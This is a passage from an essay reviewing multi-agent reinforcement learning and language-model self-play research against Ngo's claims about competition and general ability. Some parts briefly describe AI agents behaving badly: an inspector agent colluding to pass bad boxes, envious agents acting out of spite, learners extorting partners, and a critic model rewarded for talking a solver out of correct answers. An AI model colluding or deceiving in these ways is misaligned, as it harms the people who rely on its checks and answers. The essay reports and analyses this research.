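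The number of stages also depended on how much the world was randomized. With random walls and starting positions, all six stages appeared even in one-against-one games with a fixed set of boxes. Without walls, teams of one to three reached only four stages. One-against-one games without walls reached two, and in most of those runs the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. Smaller design choices could also have large effects. For instance, learning could take much longer when each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team. Leibo and colleagues hoped that other learners would spare people some of the work of inventing problems. The agents here did invent problems for each other, but people still had to build a world that made this possible.

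Some variants of the game used food, which made them even closer to Ngo's example. In one, the seekers earned 3 points for every pellet they collected and the hiders lost 3. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Agents learned to build with boxes whether the reward depended on sight or on food, which fits Ngo's idea that the competition matters more than the particular reward. However, Baker and colleagues had changed the rules along with the reward, and the comparison covers only behaviour inside the game. The reward could also affect what the agents built. In another variant, hiders got extra reward for eating food that moved around, and they built forts large enough to enclose the area where it appeared. When that area was bigger,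 they ignored the food and built small forts for themselves.

### Competition compared with curiosity

An agent can also learn without opponents if it earns reward for novelty. Baker and colleagues tried this in the same kind of world. In the simplest version, a program counts how often the agent has reached each situation and gives a reward of $0.1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the count. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth 0.01, so the agent earns the most by looking for situations it has rarely reached.

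The result depended on what counted as a situation. If the program recorded only where the boxes were, the agent moved around a lot and pushed the boxes. If it also recorded their rotation and speed, the agent moved them much less. The boxes moved even less when there were several agents and the program recorded everything they could observe. With so many details, almost any small movement probably produces a new situation. A more advanced curiosity method, which rewards the agent for observations that a second network predicts badly, did only slightly better.

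Baker and colleagues conclude that curiosity, unlike competition, requires a person to pick out the interesting details. The claim about curiosity is well supported for the methods they tried. But they used movement as a stand-in for meaningful behaviour, and a fort that stays locked for most of the game involves little movement. Competition in hide-and-seek also relied on people choosing what was interesting, since the designers filled the world with boxes, ramps and locks.

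### How far the skills carried over

The skill claim needs evidence of transfer, which none of this provides. Bansal and colleagues ran a small test by removing a humanoid sumo wrestler's opponent and pushing the wrestler with bursts of simulated wind. Under the weakest wind, it lasted an average of 372 of a possible 500 steps, while a humanoid trained alone to walk lasted 179. Under the strongest wind, the figures were 123 and 95. The wrestler had not trained with wind, so its balance did transfer. But sumo largely trains an agent to withstand pushes, unlike walking, so an agent trained alone against random pushes would have been a fairer comparison.

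Baker and colleagues tested hide-and-seek agents more broadly, on five single-agent tasks they designed with the same controls and kinds of object as the game. They compared these agents with agents trained on curiosity and agents that started from scratch. They trained all the agents on each task, but for the counting task they trained only a small added network that read the answer from the agent's memory.

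| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both others |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
| Object Counting | Predict how many of six boxes went left before they passed out of sight | Slightly worse than the curiosity agents |
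| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as agents that started from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

Three slight wins and two slight losses are a modest result after hundreds of millions of games, and Baker and colleagues themselves call the differences "not drastic". They ran most tests with only three training runs per method. The loss on Shelter Construction is especially notable because the hiders had become known for building shelters from boxes.

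Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each of the six stages. On Lock and Return, scores rose with every stage, and agents from the last stage scored 20% higher than those from the first. Memory for places apparently improved as the competition progressed. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as the rest. On the counting task, first-stage agents did much better than all the others, which had lost the ability.

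Their explanation is that the agents reused what they had learned about perceiving the world but not what they had learned to do in it. Fort building may be so mixed up with the rest of the game, such as the presence of seekers and the timing of the preparation phase, that further training can't easily separate it. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, an impressive strategy inside a game is weak evidence that the agent has a skill it can use elsewhere. A possible remedy would be to train agents on many games, so that no skill is tied to only one of them.

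### Many games instead of one

DeepMind tried this remedy on a large scale. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated world in which a program generates both the landscape and the game. Each player has a goal made up of simple relations between players, objects and floors, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere." Hide-and-seek takes one relation per player, since the seeker has to see its opponent and the hider has to avoid being seen. The agent receives a description of its goal and earns 1 point for each time step at which the goal is met. Some games make the players opponents, some make them partners, and some let each succeed independently.

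Having a purple sphere near a black pyramid has no value in itself, so these rewards are purely proxies. The agent trained on about 700,000 different games. A program kept changing the selection based on the agent's results, which proved particularly important for learning. Stooke and colleagues then tested the agent on games they had held back, including versions of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag. It earned some reward in every test that a human could solve. This is an easy standard to meet, because the goal has to hold for only one of 900 time steps to earn a point. But an agent trained on only a fixed collection of games would probably have earned no reward in some of the tests.

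More impressively, about 30 minutes of further training on a new task greatly improved the agent's score, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely. This is a much stronger benefit than the hide-and-seek agents showed in their five tests, plausibly because the XLand agent had trained on a variety of games. The new tasks still used XLand's controls, objects and physics, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

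Stooke and colleagues also noticed habits that weren't specific to any one game. The agent often experimented until it recognised that it had reached its goal. It would also tag another player that held an object relevant to its own goal, whatever that player was trying to do. These habits resemble the general tendencies that Ngo expected from competition. But the agent read a new goal for every game, so the habits may have been useful ways to reach whatever goal it was given.

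In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team made the world harder by letting objects react with each other. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close and leave a purple cube behind. The agent, AdA, is not always told these rules and sometimes has to find them by experiment. The world allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks. AdA gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between them, so in training it earns more reward if it uses the early attempts to find out how things work. After training, the team froze the network and gave AdA new tasks that people had written. It adapted to them within minutes, about as fast as human players who had practised in the same world.

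AdA is the best evidence in this line of work that agents can acquire a general ability, in this case learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, from rewards of no value in themselves. It is weaker evidence that competition produces such abilities. AdA's tasks could include other players, but its training also depended on a program that picked tasks neither too easy nor too hard for the agent, much as an equal opponent keeps the difficulty suitable in self-play. Many of AdA's new problems came from a task generator combined with this selection method, which fits Ngo's remark that a complex environment could take the place of other agents.

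## Simulated worlds that reward working together

Unlike sumo wrestlers, who are pure rivals, the gatherers in Ngo's food world would sometimes all eat more if they worked together. Whether learners discover this depends on which behaviors the world rewards and on how much each agent gains from the others' success. Researchers have varied both. Most of them measured how much reward a group earned in its training game, which is evidence of cooperation but only weak evidence of whether the agents learned anything useful outside the game.

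### Selfish learners in two small worlds

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and other DeepMind researchers (2017) studied what agents do when each earns reward only for itself. They built a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple earns 1 point and grows back after a set time. The agents can also fire a beam, and an agent that is hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

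After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often in worlds where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, an agent gained nothing by removing its rival, and even the most far-sighted agents didn't learn to attack.

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey. When one of them touches it, each wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Increasing either this distance or the extra reward for being together led to more joint captures. Some wolves learned to meet first and then hunt together, while others learned to find the prey and wait beside it for their partner.

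Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone. In each game, the larger network helped with the more difficult strategy, whether or not that strategy was cooperative. More capable agents in a food world might therefore get better at either cooperating or stealing.

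Apples were worth 1 point throughout, yet the agents became peaceful or aggressive depending on other features of the simulated world. This fits Ngo's view that the reward function alone determines little of the behaviour. But an agent that attacks when apples are scarce may be attacking only to get apples, so the result doesn't show whether aggression had become a goal of its own.

### Sharing part of the reward

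Instead of changing the world, a designer can give each agent a share in the others' success. The simplest way is to blend its own reward with the group's average:

$$r_i=(1-w)\,\rho_i+w\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is what agent $i$ earns by itself, $\bar{\rho}$ is the average over the group, including agent $i$, and $r_i$ is the reward agent $i$ learns from. With $w=0$ every agent is selfish, and with $w=1$ all agents receive the same reward. Agents in hide-and-seek fully shared their rewards within each team.

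A small change in $w$ can make no difference at all or change the whole game. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Blending turns these payoffs into the following rewards:

| Own move | Other's move | Own payoff | Group average | Blended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
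| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | $3$ |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 2.5 | $5-2.5w$ |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 2.5 | $2.5w$ |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | $1$ |

Cooperating is better against a defector if $2.5w>1$, which means $w$ is above 0.4. It is better against a cooperator if $3>5-2.5w$, which means $w$ is above 0.8. So whatever the other player does, defecting is best when $w$ is below 0.4 and cooperating is best when $w$ is above 0.8.

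Between 0.4 and 0.8, the best reply is the opposite of the other player's move. Two selfish players who would otherwise both defect may end up with one always cooperating and the other always defecting. Together they earn 5 points instead of 2, but the defector gets all 5. A designer who looked only at the group's total would see an improvement and might miss that one agent was exploiting the other.

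### OpenAI Five's team spirit

OpenAI used the same formula to train a team for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) calls the weight $w$ "team spirit". OpenAI ultimately wanted heroes that play for the team, which corresponds to a weight of 1, but started at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during the ten months of training.

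They started with a low $w$ because a beginner can't easily tell from a shared reward what it did right. Suppose the five heroes' individual rewards vary independently and by equal amounts. With $w=1$, each hero receives a fifth of everyone's reward, so 80% of the variance in its reward comes from its teammates. With $w=0.3$, it receives 76% of its own reward and 6% of each teammate's, so only about 2% of the variance comes from teammates. This much clearer signal helps the hero learn the basics of fighting. Berner and colleagues also subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's, which kept the game zero-sum between the teams however much the teammates shared.

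In small test runs, a weight of 0 was best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best late in training, though they didn't test this separately. When they later trained a second system from scratch, it reached the original's level without full sharing, using a weight of only 0.8. They also briefly tried drawing the weight at random for each game and showing it to the agents. They hoped a mixture of selfish and selfless games would encourage new styles of play, but dropped the idea because it didn't seem to help.

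The resulting system, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Agents can therefore learn sophisticated teamwork from a reward that shifts from mostly individual to shared. These results don't show that agents can cooperate with strangers, because copies of a single policy controlled all five heroes on the team, both in these games and in training.

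### Penalties for unequal rewards

Blending treats every point another agent earns alike. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead penalised differences between agents, following an economic model of people who dislike unequal outcomes. Agent $i$ learns from

$$u_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0)$$

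where $r_i$ is its ordinary reward, $N$ is the number of agents and $e_i$ is a running total of its rewards in which older ones gradually fade. The term with $\alpha$ penalises an agent for having less than others, and the term with $\beta$ penalises it for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare the two to envy and guilt. They got their best results with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$. If one of five agents has a running total of 10 and the others have 0, an envious agent with nothing loses 12.5 at that step, while a guilty agent with everything loses only 0.5.

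They tested these penalties in two five-player games, both of which became standard. In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only if somebody leaves it to clean a polluted water source. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another lose 50. Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both.

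Guilt solved the problem in Cleanup. An agent with more apples than the others could reduce its penalty by cleaning, which grew apples for everyone. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five could protect the apples. When a greedy agent pulled ahead, the envious one immediately lost reward and could narrow the gap by fining it, so the greedy agents learned to hold back. This resembles the watchman in Leibo and colleagues' fishery, except that envy gives the watchman its own reason to do the work. The solution was very wasteful because the group lost much of what it gained to fines.

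Overharvesting brings an immediate reward, but the damage comes much later, so it is hard for agents to learn that overharvesting caused it. The penalties arrive while the greedy agent is still picking, and their benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed them.

The penalties also produced behaviour unrelated to protecting a shared resource. In one test, two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer agent's remaining apples. Selfish agents ignored the button because it gained them nothing, but envious agents pressed it. In a similar test, guilty agents gave away their own apples. Selfish agents could exploit them in Cleanup, so guilt worked well only if nearly every agent had it. A reward term that helps a group in one game can make agents spiteful or easy to exploit in another.

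### Rewards for influencing others

An agent can't coordinate with partners that ignore it. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a reward for changing what others do. For agent $k$, it is

$$c_k=\sum_{j\neq k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(a_j\mid a_k,s_j)\;\Big\|\;p(a_j\mid s_j)\,\Big]$$

The first probability describes what agent $j$ is likely to do in its situation $s_j$, given the action $a_k$ that agent $k$ actually took. The training program gets the second by working out what $j$ would have done after each of the other actions $k$ could have taken, and averaging the results. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. For example, suppose $j$ would go left half the time on average, but goes left 90% of the time after what $k$ just did. Agent $k$ then gets a reward of about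 0.37. If $j$ would have behaved the same way whatever $k$ did, $k$ gets no reward.

Groups with this reward earned more in both Cleanup and Harvest than ordinary agents. They also did better than agents that could see each other's actions but got no reward for influence. In a Cleanup recording, one influencer had learned to move only when going for an apple, so a partner could tell from its movements that there was an apple outside the partner's field of view. This was a simple form of communication, one of the skills Ngo hoped for, and the designers had not specified any signals for it.

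Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents can also influence others in uncooperative ways. An agent could block a rival's path, for example. In a second experiment, they rewarded influence only when it came through messages, which the listener could ignore. They argue that a listener that learns only from its own reward will respond only to messages it finds useful. This is reasonable for a listener with enough experience, but misleading messages might still influence it until it learns to ignore them. In Cleanup, the messages worked best when the speaker learned them from the influence reward alone, with no reward for apples.

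### Mixed preferences and learned payments

In all these groups, the designer chose how much agents should care about each other, and usually gave everyone the same preference. People differ in this respect, which psychologists call social value orientation. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle. If an agent earns $r_i$ and the others earn $\bar{r}_{-i}$ on average, the angle is

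$$\theta=\arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

It is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it earns as much as the others on average, and 90° if only the others earn anything. An agent that earns 4 while the others average 2 is at about 27°. Each agent has a target angle, and it loses reward in proportion to how far the actual angle is from the target. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, from which they drew a new group of five for each game. The table shows the average total reward at the end of training in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest where the apples grow in separate patches:

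| Population | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° (selfish) | 588 | −10 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All at 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

The mixed population with an average of 75° did by far the best in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues attribute benefits like this to diversity, but they trained no uniform population at 75°, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. At 45°, where they trained both mixed and uniform populations, mixing made little difference in Cleanup, and the difference in Harvest was small compared with the variation between runs.

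Their stronger argument for diversity is that it makes agents more flexible. In uniform altruistic populations, a few agents collected most of the reward while the others did the work for the group, and kept doing it even when the group changed completely. McKee and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn a general policy, and report that agents from mixed populations learned more general ones. According to a later paper, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), how such diversity helps agents deal with new partners is still under-explored.

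Agents can also learn to motivate each other. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a second learned function that decides how much to reward the others for which actions. To improve this function, an agent estimates how a reward will change what the recipient learns, and how the recipient's new behaviour will affect the agent's own reward from the game. In Cleanup, an apple picker can gain by rewarding another agent for cleaning, because cleaning makes more apples grow. Agents that learned to give rewards often found a nearly optimal division of labour, and unlike the envious agents, they needed no built-in concern about anyone's share. But the method requires agents to predict how their partners learn, which is much easier in a simulation than among agents from different developers.

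### Partners the agents have never met

An agent that works well with its training partners may fail with others. DeepMind's test suite Melting Pot, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures this with more than 80 scenarios. Agents first train together in a game such as Cleanup. The test then puts some of them into the same game with agents they have never met, which may be selfish, cooperative or cooperative only with agents that also cooperate. Agents trained to maximise the group's reward were often less robust in these tests than agents trained on their own reward. A high group score in training is therefore weak evidence that agents have learned to cooperate in general.

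Shared reward can teach narrow habits because it makes partners predictable. When two agents in Cleanup receive the same reward, and one always cleans while the other always picks apples, neither gains by switching and neither has to learn the other's job. If two cleaners from different pairs were then matched, they would keep the river clean but pick no apples. Agents that share all their rewards also have no reason to exploit each other, so they never meet an exploiter in training and don't learn to stop helping one. Hughes and colleagues similarly describe agents with a group reward as overfitted to their partners.

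Full sharing ($w=1$) can also make agents idle, even though an agent gains nothing by leaving work to others if the group earns less as a result. The problem arises during learning. In a group of five, an agent that earns 10 points for the team raises its own reward by only 2, and it gets the same 2 when a teammate earns the points while it stands still. If its first unskilled attempts also hinder a skilled teammate, the shared reward falls and the agent learns to stay out of the way. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. It differs from the free-riding of selfish agents, who leave the cleaning to others because they earn more that way.

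A third risk is that agents cooperate against somebody else. Suppose one agent packs boxes, another inspects them, and both earn a point for every box that passes. The inspector then gains by letting bad boxes through. Giving each agent its own reward removes this incentive, but selfish agents can also learn to collude if they meet often. Even in the original prisoner's dilemma, the two prisoners cooperate by not confessing, which is good for them and bad for the police. Designers who reward cooperation therefore need to check who it might harm.

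### Rewarding agents for the success of relatives

Most team games divide agents into partners and opponents. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, propose a gradual scale based on evolution, where helping a relative can spread one's own genes. Each agent has a list of artificial genes, and $h$ is the fraction that two agents have in common. When agents $i$ and $j$ interact, agent $i$ earns

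$$r_i^{*}=r_i+h\,r_j$$

For two players, this is equivalent to the blended reward. Dividing the blended reward by $1-w/2$, which doesn't change which move is best, gives $r_i+\frac{w}{2-w}\,r_j$. The thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 for $w$ in the earlier prisoner's dilemma correspond to 1/4 and 2/3 for $h$. Two agents that share three out of four genes always do best to cooperate, and two that share none always do best to defect. Unlike $w$, $h$ can differ for every pair.

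Rosseau and colleagues tested the reward in a simpler prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that cooperates loses $c$ and the other gains $b$. With this reward, an agent benefits from cooperating if $hb>c$, which is Hamilton's rule from biology. If $b=2$ and $c=1$, for example, agents should help those with which they share more than half of their genes. The experiment used 64 agents, one for every possible combination of six genes with two variants each. They could recognise one another but couldn't see each other's genes, and they learned to cooperate with close enough relatives, as the rule predicts. With ordinary rewards, they all defected.

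The match with Hamilton's rule is not very surprising, since the reward makes cooperation the better move in exactly the cases where the rule predicts it. In a second, less direct experiment, the agents had to treat everyone alike but met relatives more often than strangers. Cooperation spread more when contact between families was rare, and a little appeared even without the new reward.

Rosseau and colleagues hope for more complex behaviour in a richer world, where agents would gather food and water, fight, and have offspring whose genes mutate. This world would be very similar to Ngo's food world. An agent might share 60% of its genes with each of two others that share only 20% with each other, and might learn to mediate between them or side with one. The richer world is only a proposal so far. In the experiments, agents only choose between two moves, so the results don't show that such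 rewards lead to growing social intelligence.

### Cooperation from varied partners

Agents can also learn to cooperate without any reward for the success of others. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained selfish agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program. Five randomly chosen numbers set the program's probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent wasn't told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves.

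The learners learned to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple programs, the learners defected. They also defected when the programs were kept but the learners were told at the start of each game whom they were facing. So to cooperate, the learners needed both varied partners and a reason to find out what each partner was like.

Weis and colleagues ran further experiments to explain this. An agent trained only against the simple programs learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, making cooperation worthwhile for its partner but defecting often enough to keep the larger share. When they trained two extorters against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, both within a game and over the course of training,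 and the pair ended up cooperating. In the full experiment, the simple programs keep every learner adaptable, which exposes it to the same pressure to cooperate from other learners.

The cooperation thus arises from attempts to exploit a partner, unlike the altruism that McKee and colleagues build in. It may be less dependable, since an agent that has learned to extort adaptable partners could do so again when it meets one that can't push back. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could scale to large AI models, which already adapt to information in a conversation or task. But their evidence comes from small networks with two possible moves, and it is uncertain whether the same pressures would lead to cooperation in a world where agents also have to learn how to hunt or clean.

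Even so, this is close to the companion test of Ngo's goal claim, which keeps the reward the same and changes only the other agents. The payoffs stayed the same, and whether the learners cooperated or defected depended on their partners. But for one of the two learning methods, removing the simple programs also removed some preliminary training, so the partners weren't the only thing that changed. More importantly, Weis and colleagues measured behaviour only in the game the agents had trained on, so we can't tell whether the agents value cooperation or want only points.

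## Language models trained on games and teamwork

Ngo expected agents to become generally intelligent by competing and cooperating in a simulated world. The most general AI systems since then have been large language models, which get most of their ability from text that people wrote. These models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, which is called pretraining, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI started from a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of text and added about 15 trillion tokens of text and images before reinforcement learning, according to the finished model's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

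Researchers have since used games to improve models that already have a lot of general ability. For example, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model from Alibaba, solves 73% of the competition problems in the maths test MATH500 before any training on games.

So far, the prediction has been wrong about where general ability would come from. A weaker version may still be right: game rewards could add general skills to a model that already has many. This is easier to test than transfer from hide-and-seek was, because many standard maths and science tests have nothing to do with the games. But the results are harder to interpret, because a score could rise either because the model learned something from the games or only because training made it better at using what it had learned from text.

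### Three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three text-based two-player games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a three-card deck and decides whether to bet. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade resources without knowing how much the other player values them.

On each turn, the model receives a description of the game so far, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move. The same model plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which side it is playing. The model receives a reward only at the end of the game, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The quality of its reasoning doesn't affect the reward.

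For each game $G$ and seat $p$, the method keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of past results. After a game with result $R_p$, it updates this average and computes how much better or worse than usual the player did:

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p}+0.05\,R_p,\qquad A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}$$

A positive $A_{G,p}$ makes everything the model wrote in that seat more likely, including its reasoning, and a negative one makes it less likely.

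To see why each seat needs its own average, suppose the first player wins 70% of games (scored 1) and loses the rest (scored −1). Its average result is 0.4, so a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. For the second player, a win counts as 1.4 and a loss as −0.6. With one average for both seats, $b$ would be zero because the two results always cancel, and the first player would get 0.4 too much in every game just for moving first. Over many games this makes no difference, because the extra 0.4 applies equally to every move, but in a single batch it adds noise.

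Without separate averages, the noise shrank the model's written reasoning from about 2,000 characters to almost none, leaving bare moves such as "bet". Its maths accuracy fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about when this happened, placing it anywhere from within 100 training steps to after 200. With separate averages, the reasoning stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters. A model that can play the game without written reasoning can still earn a win-or-lose reward, so a skill that matters outside the game can disappear during training.

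### Results outside the games

Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of maths problems, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. As a control, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning game records from Qwen3-32B, a larger model that had played against itself. These are the average scores over the eight tests:

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
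|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

These gains are much larger than those the hide-and-seek agents showed after hundreds of millions of games, and they took only 400 steps of 128 samples each, or 51,200 samples. Such quick improvement in maths from playing tic-tac-toe and poker suggests that the training mostly draws on what the models already know.

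The three base models gained 8.0 to 10.5 points from self-play, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 1.4. The last two had already been trained to follow instructions or reason at length, and self-play may partly duplicate that training. There is a similar hint in the game results. Against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, Qwen3-4B-Base had an average win rate of 19% across six games, and the self-play version won about 60%. But the ordinary instruction-trained version won 58% without Liu and colleagues' training.

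Self-play did better than imitation on average for every model. This is a fairly strong result, because the imitators learned from a much larger model. Still, the gain from imitation was more than half as large as the gain from self-play for Qwen3-4B-Base, and about two thirds as large for Qwen3-8B-Base. Training on a variety of games made little difference here. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, 1.1 points below the model trained on all three games.

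Liu and colleagues also looked for reasoning patterns that might carry over from games to maths. In poker, a player holding the lowest card can work out that calling a bet will lose two chips and folding only one. The model can similarly divide a maths problem into cases. The language model GPT-4.1 labelled such patterns in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the maths solutions. Expected-value calculations were common in the games (78%) but less so in maths (28%). The overlap is plausible evidence of a shared skill, but it doesn't show that the games taught it, because pretraining already exposes a model to many solutions that go through cases.

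### Fixed opponents

In another set of runs, the model played against a fixed opponent. When the opponent moved at random, training collapsed and the test scores didn't improve. Against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model improved at first and then plateaued. Its win rate against the Gemini model rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, whereas in self-play the rate stayed between 50% and 53%.

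A slow start is expected against an opponent that always wins, but that doesn't explain the plateau. At win rates of 37.5% and 62.5%, the variance is about 0.23, close to its maximum, so the results still carried information. Liu and colleagues think the model was exploiting weaknesses of that one opponent. This is the narrow-trick problem, and it fits the slower progress on other tests.

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem more clearly. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert became better at tic-tac-toe than one trained by self-play, but worse at Connect Four, which neither had played in training. A model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored exactly zero on all five other games. Yuan and colleagues describe this as overfitting to one strategy, but the zeros may also mean that the model could no longer write valid moves.

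### A cooperative game in the mixture

Yuan and colleagues added cooperation by training their model on a small version of the card game Hanabi as well as tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and must help each other with limited hints. Both players earn 1 point for each card played correctly. The model, Qwen3-4B, had already learned to reason at length, so it had less to gain than a base model.

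They tested it in three settings: alone, in a debate where models argue for and against an answer, and in a cooperative system where models work on the answer together. The scores are averages over seven sets of maths and science questions:

| Training | Alone | Debate | Cooperative system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No games | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
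| Small Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |

Training on all three games improved the model's score by 2.05 points when it worked alone and by 3.51 and 3.01 points when it worked with others. Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games teach skills for debate and cooperative games teach skills for teamwork. The debate results fit this conclusion, since both competitive specialists beat the Hanabi specialist, but the results from the cooperative system don't, because the poker specialist did exactly as well as the Hanabi specialist without ever training on a cooperative game.

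Some of the more striking gains are also small in absolute terms. The model's largest improvement on the AIME, a difficult maths competition, was 10 percentage points in the cooperative system, or three of 30 problems. When the model worked alone, its score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 39.39% to 34.85%, and all the other trained versions in the table also scored below the untrained model.

The transcripts contain better hints of social skill. In Hanabi, the model wrote that its partner might want it to play a certain card. In the cooperative system, it wrote that its partner had answered without the word that ends the conversation and might be unsure. Yuan and colleagues also classified the errors in debates on GPQA-Diamond and found 11.5% fewer coordination failures, such as ignoring what the other model had written. This resembles the understanding of other minds that Ngo hoped for, though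 pretraining text also contains many descriptions of people guessing each other's intentions.

Cooperation and competition can also occur in the same game. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model solve a maths problem and another criticise the solution. The critic earned reward for helping to correct a wrong solution or for talking the solver out of a right one. After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH500 rose from 49.4% to 51.7%. This is weak evidence for proxy rewards, because the solver's reward depended on correct maths answers, which have value in themselves.

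### How much self-play adds to imitation

Writing games by hand limits how many a model can train on, which is the "problem problem" again. In *GAMESMITH*, Li and colleagues had language models write the games. Fixed code determined the rewards and what each player could see, and a language model filled in the rules. A second model then programmed the same game from its description, and they rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different results. They ended up with 29 families of games, including the three that Liu and colleagues used, and hundreds of variants, such as tic-tac-toe on a larger board or with the centre square banned as a first move.

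The model first learned to imitate games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself, including the written reasoning, and then trained by self-play. A control model learned to imitate an equal amount of Qwen3-32B's text on maths, logic and other problems that weren't games. The table gives averages over 13 tests. *SPIRAL* used a different set of tests, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable.

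| Model | Before | Imitation, non-game problems | Imitation, games | Games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
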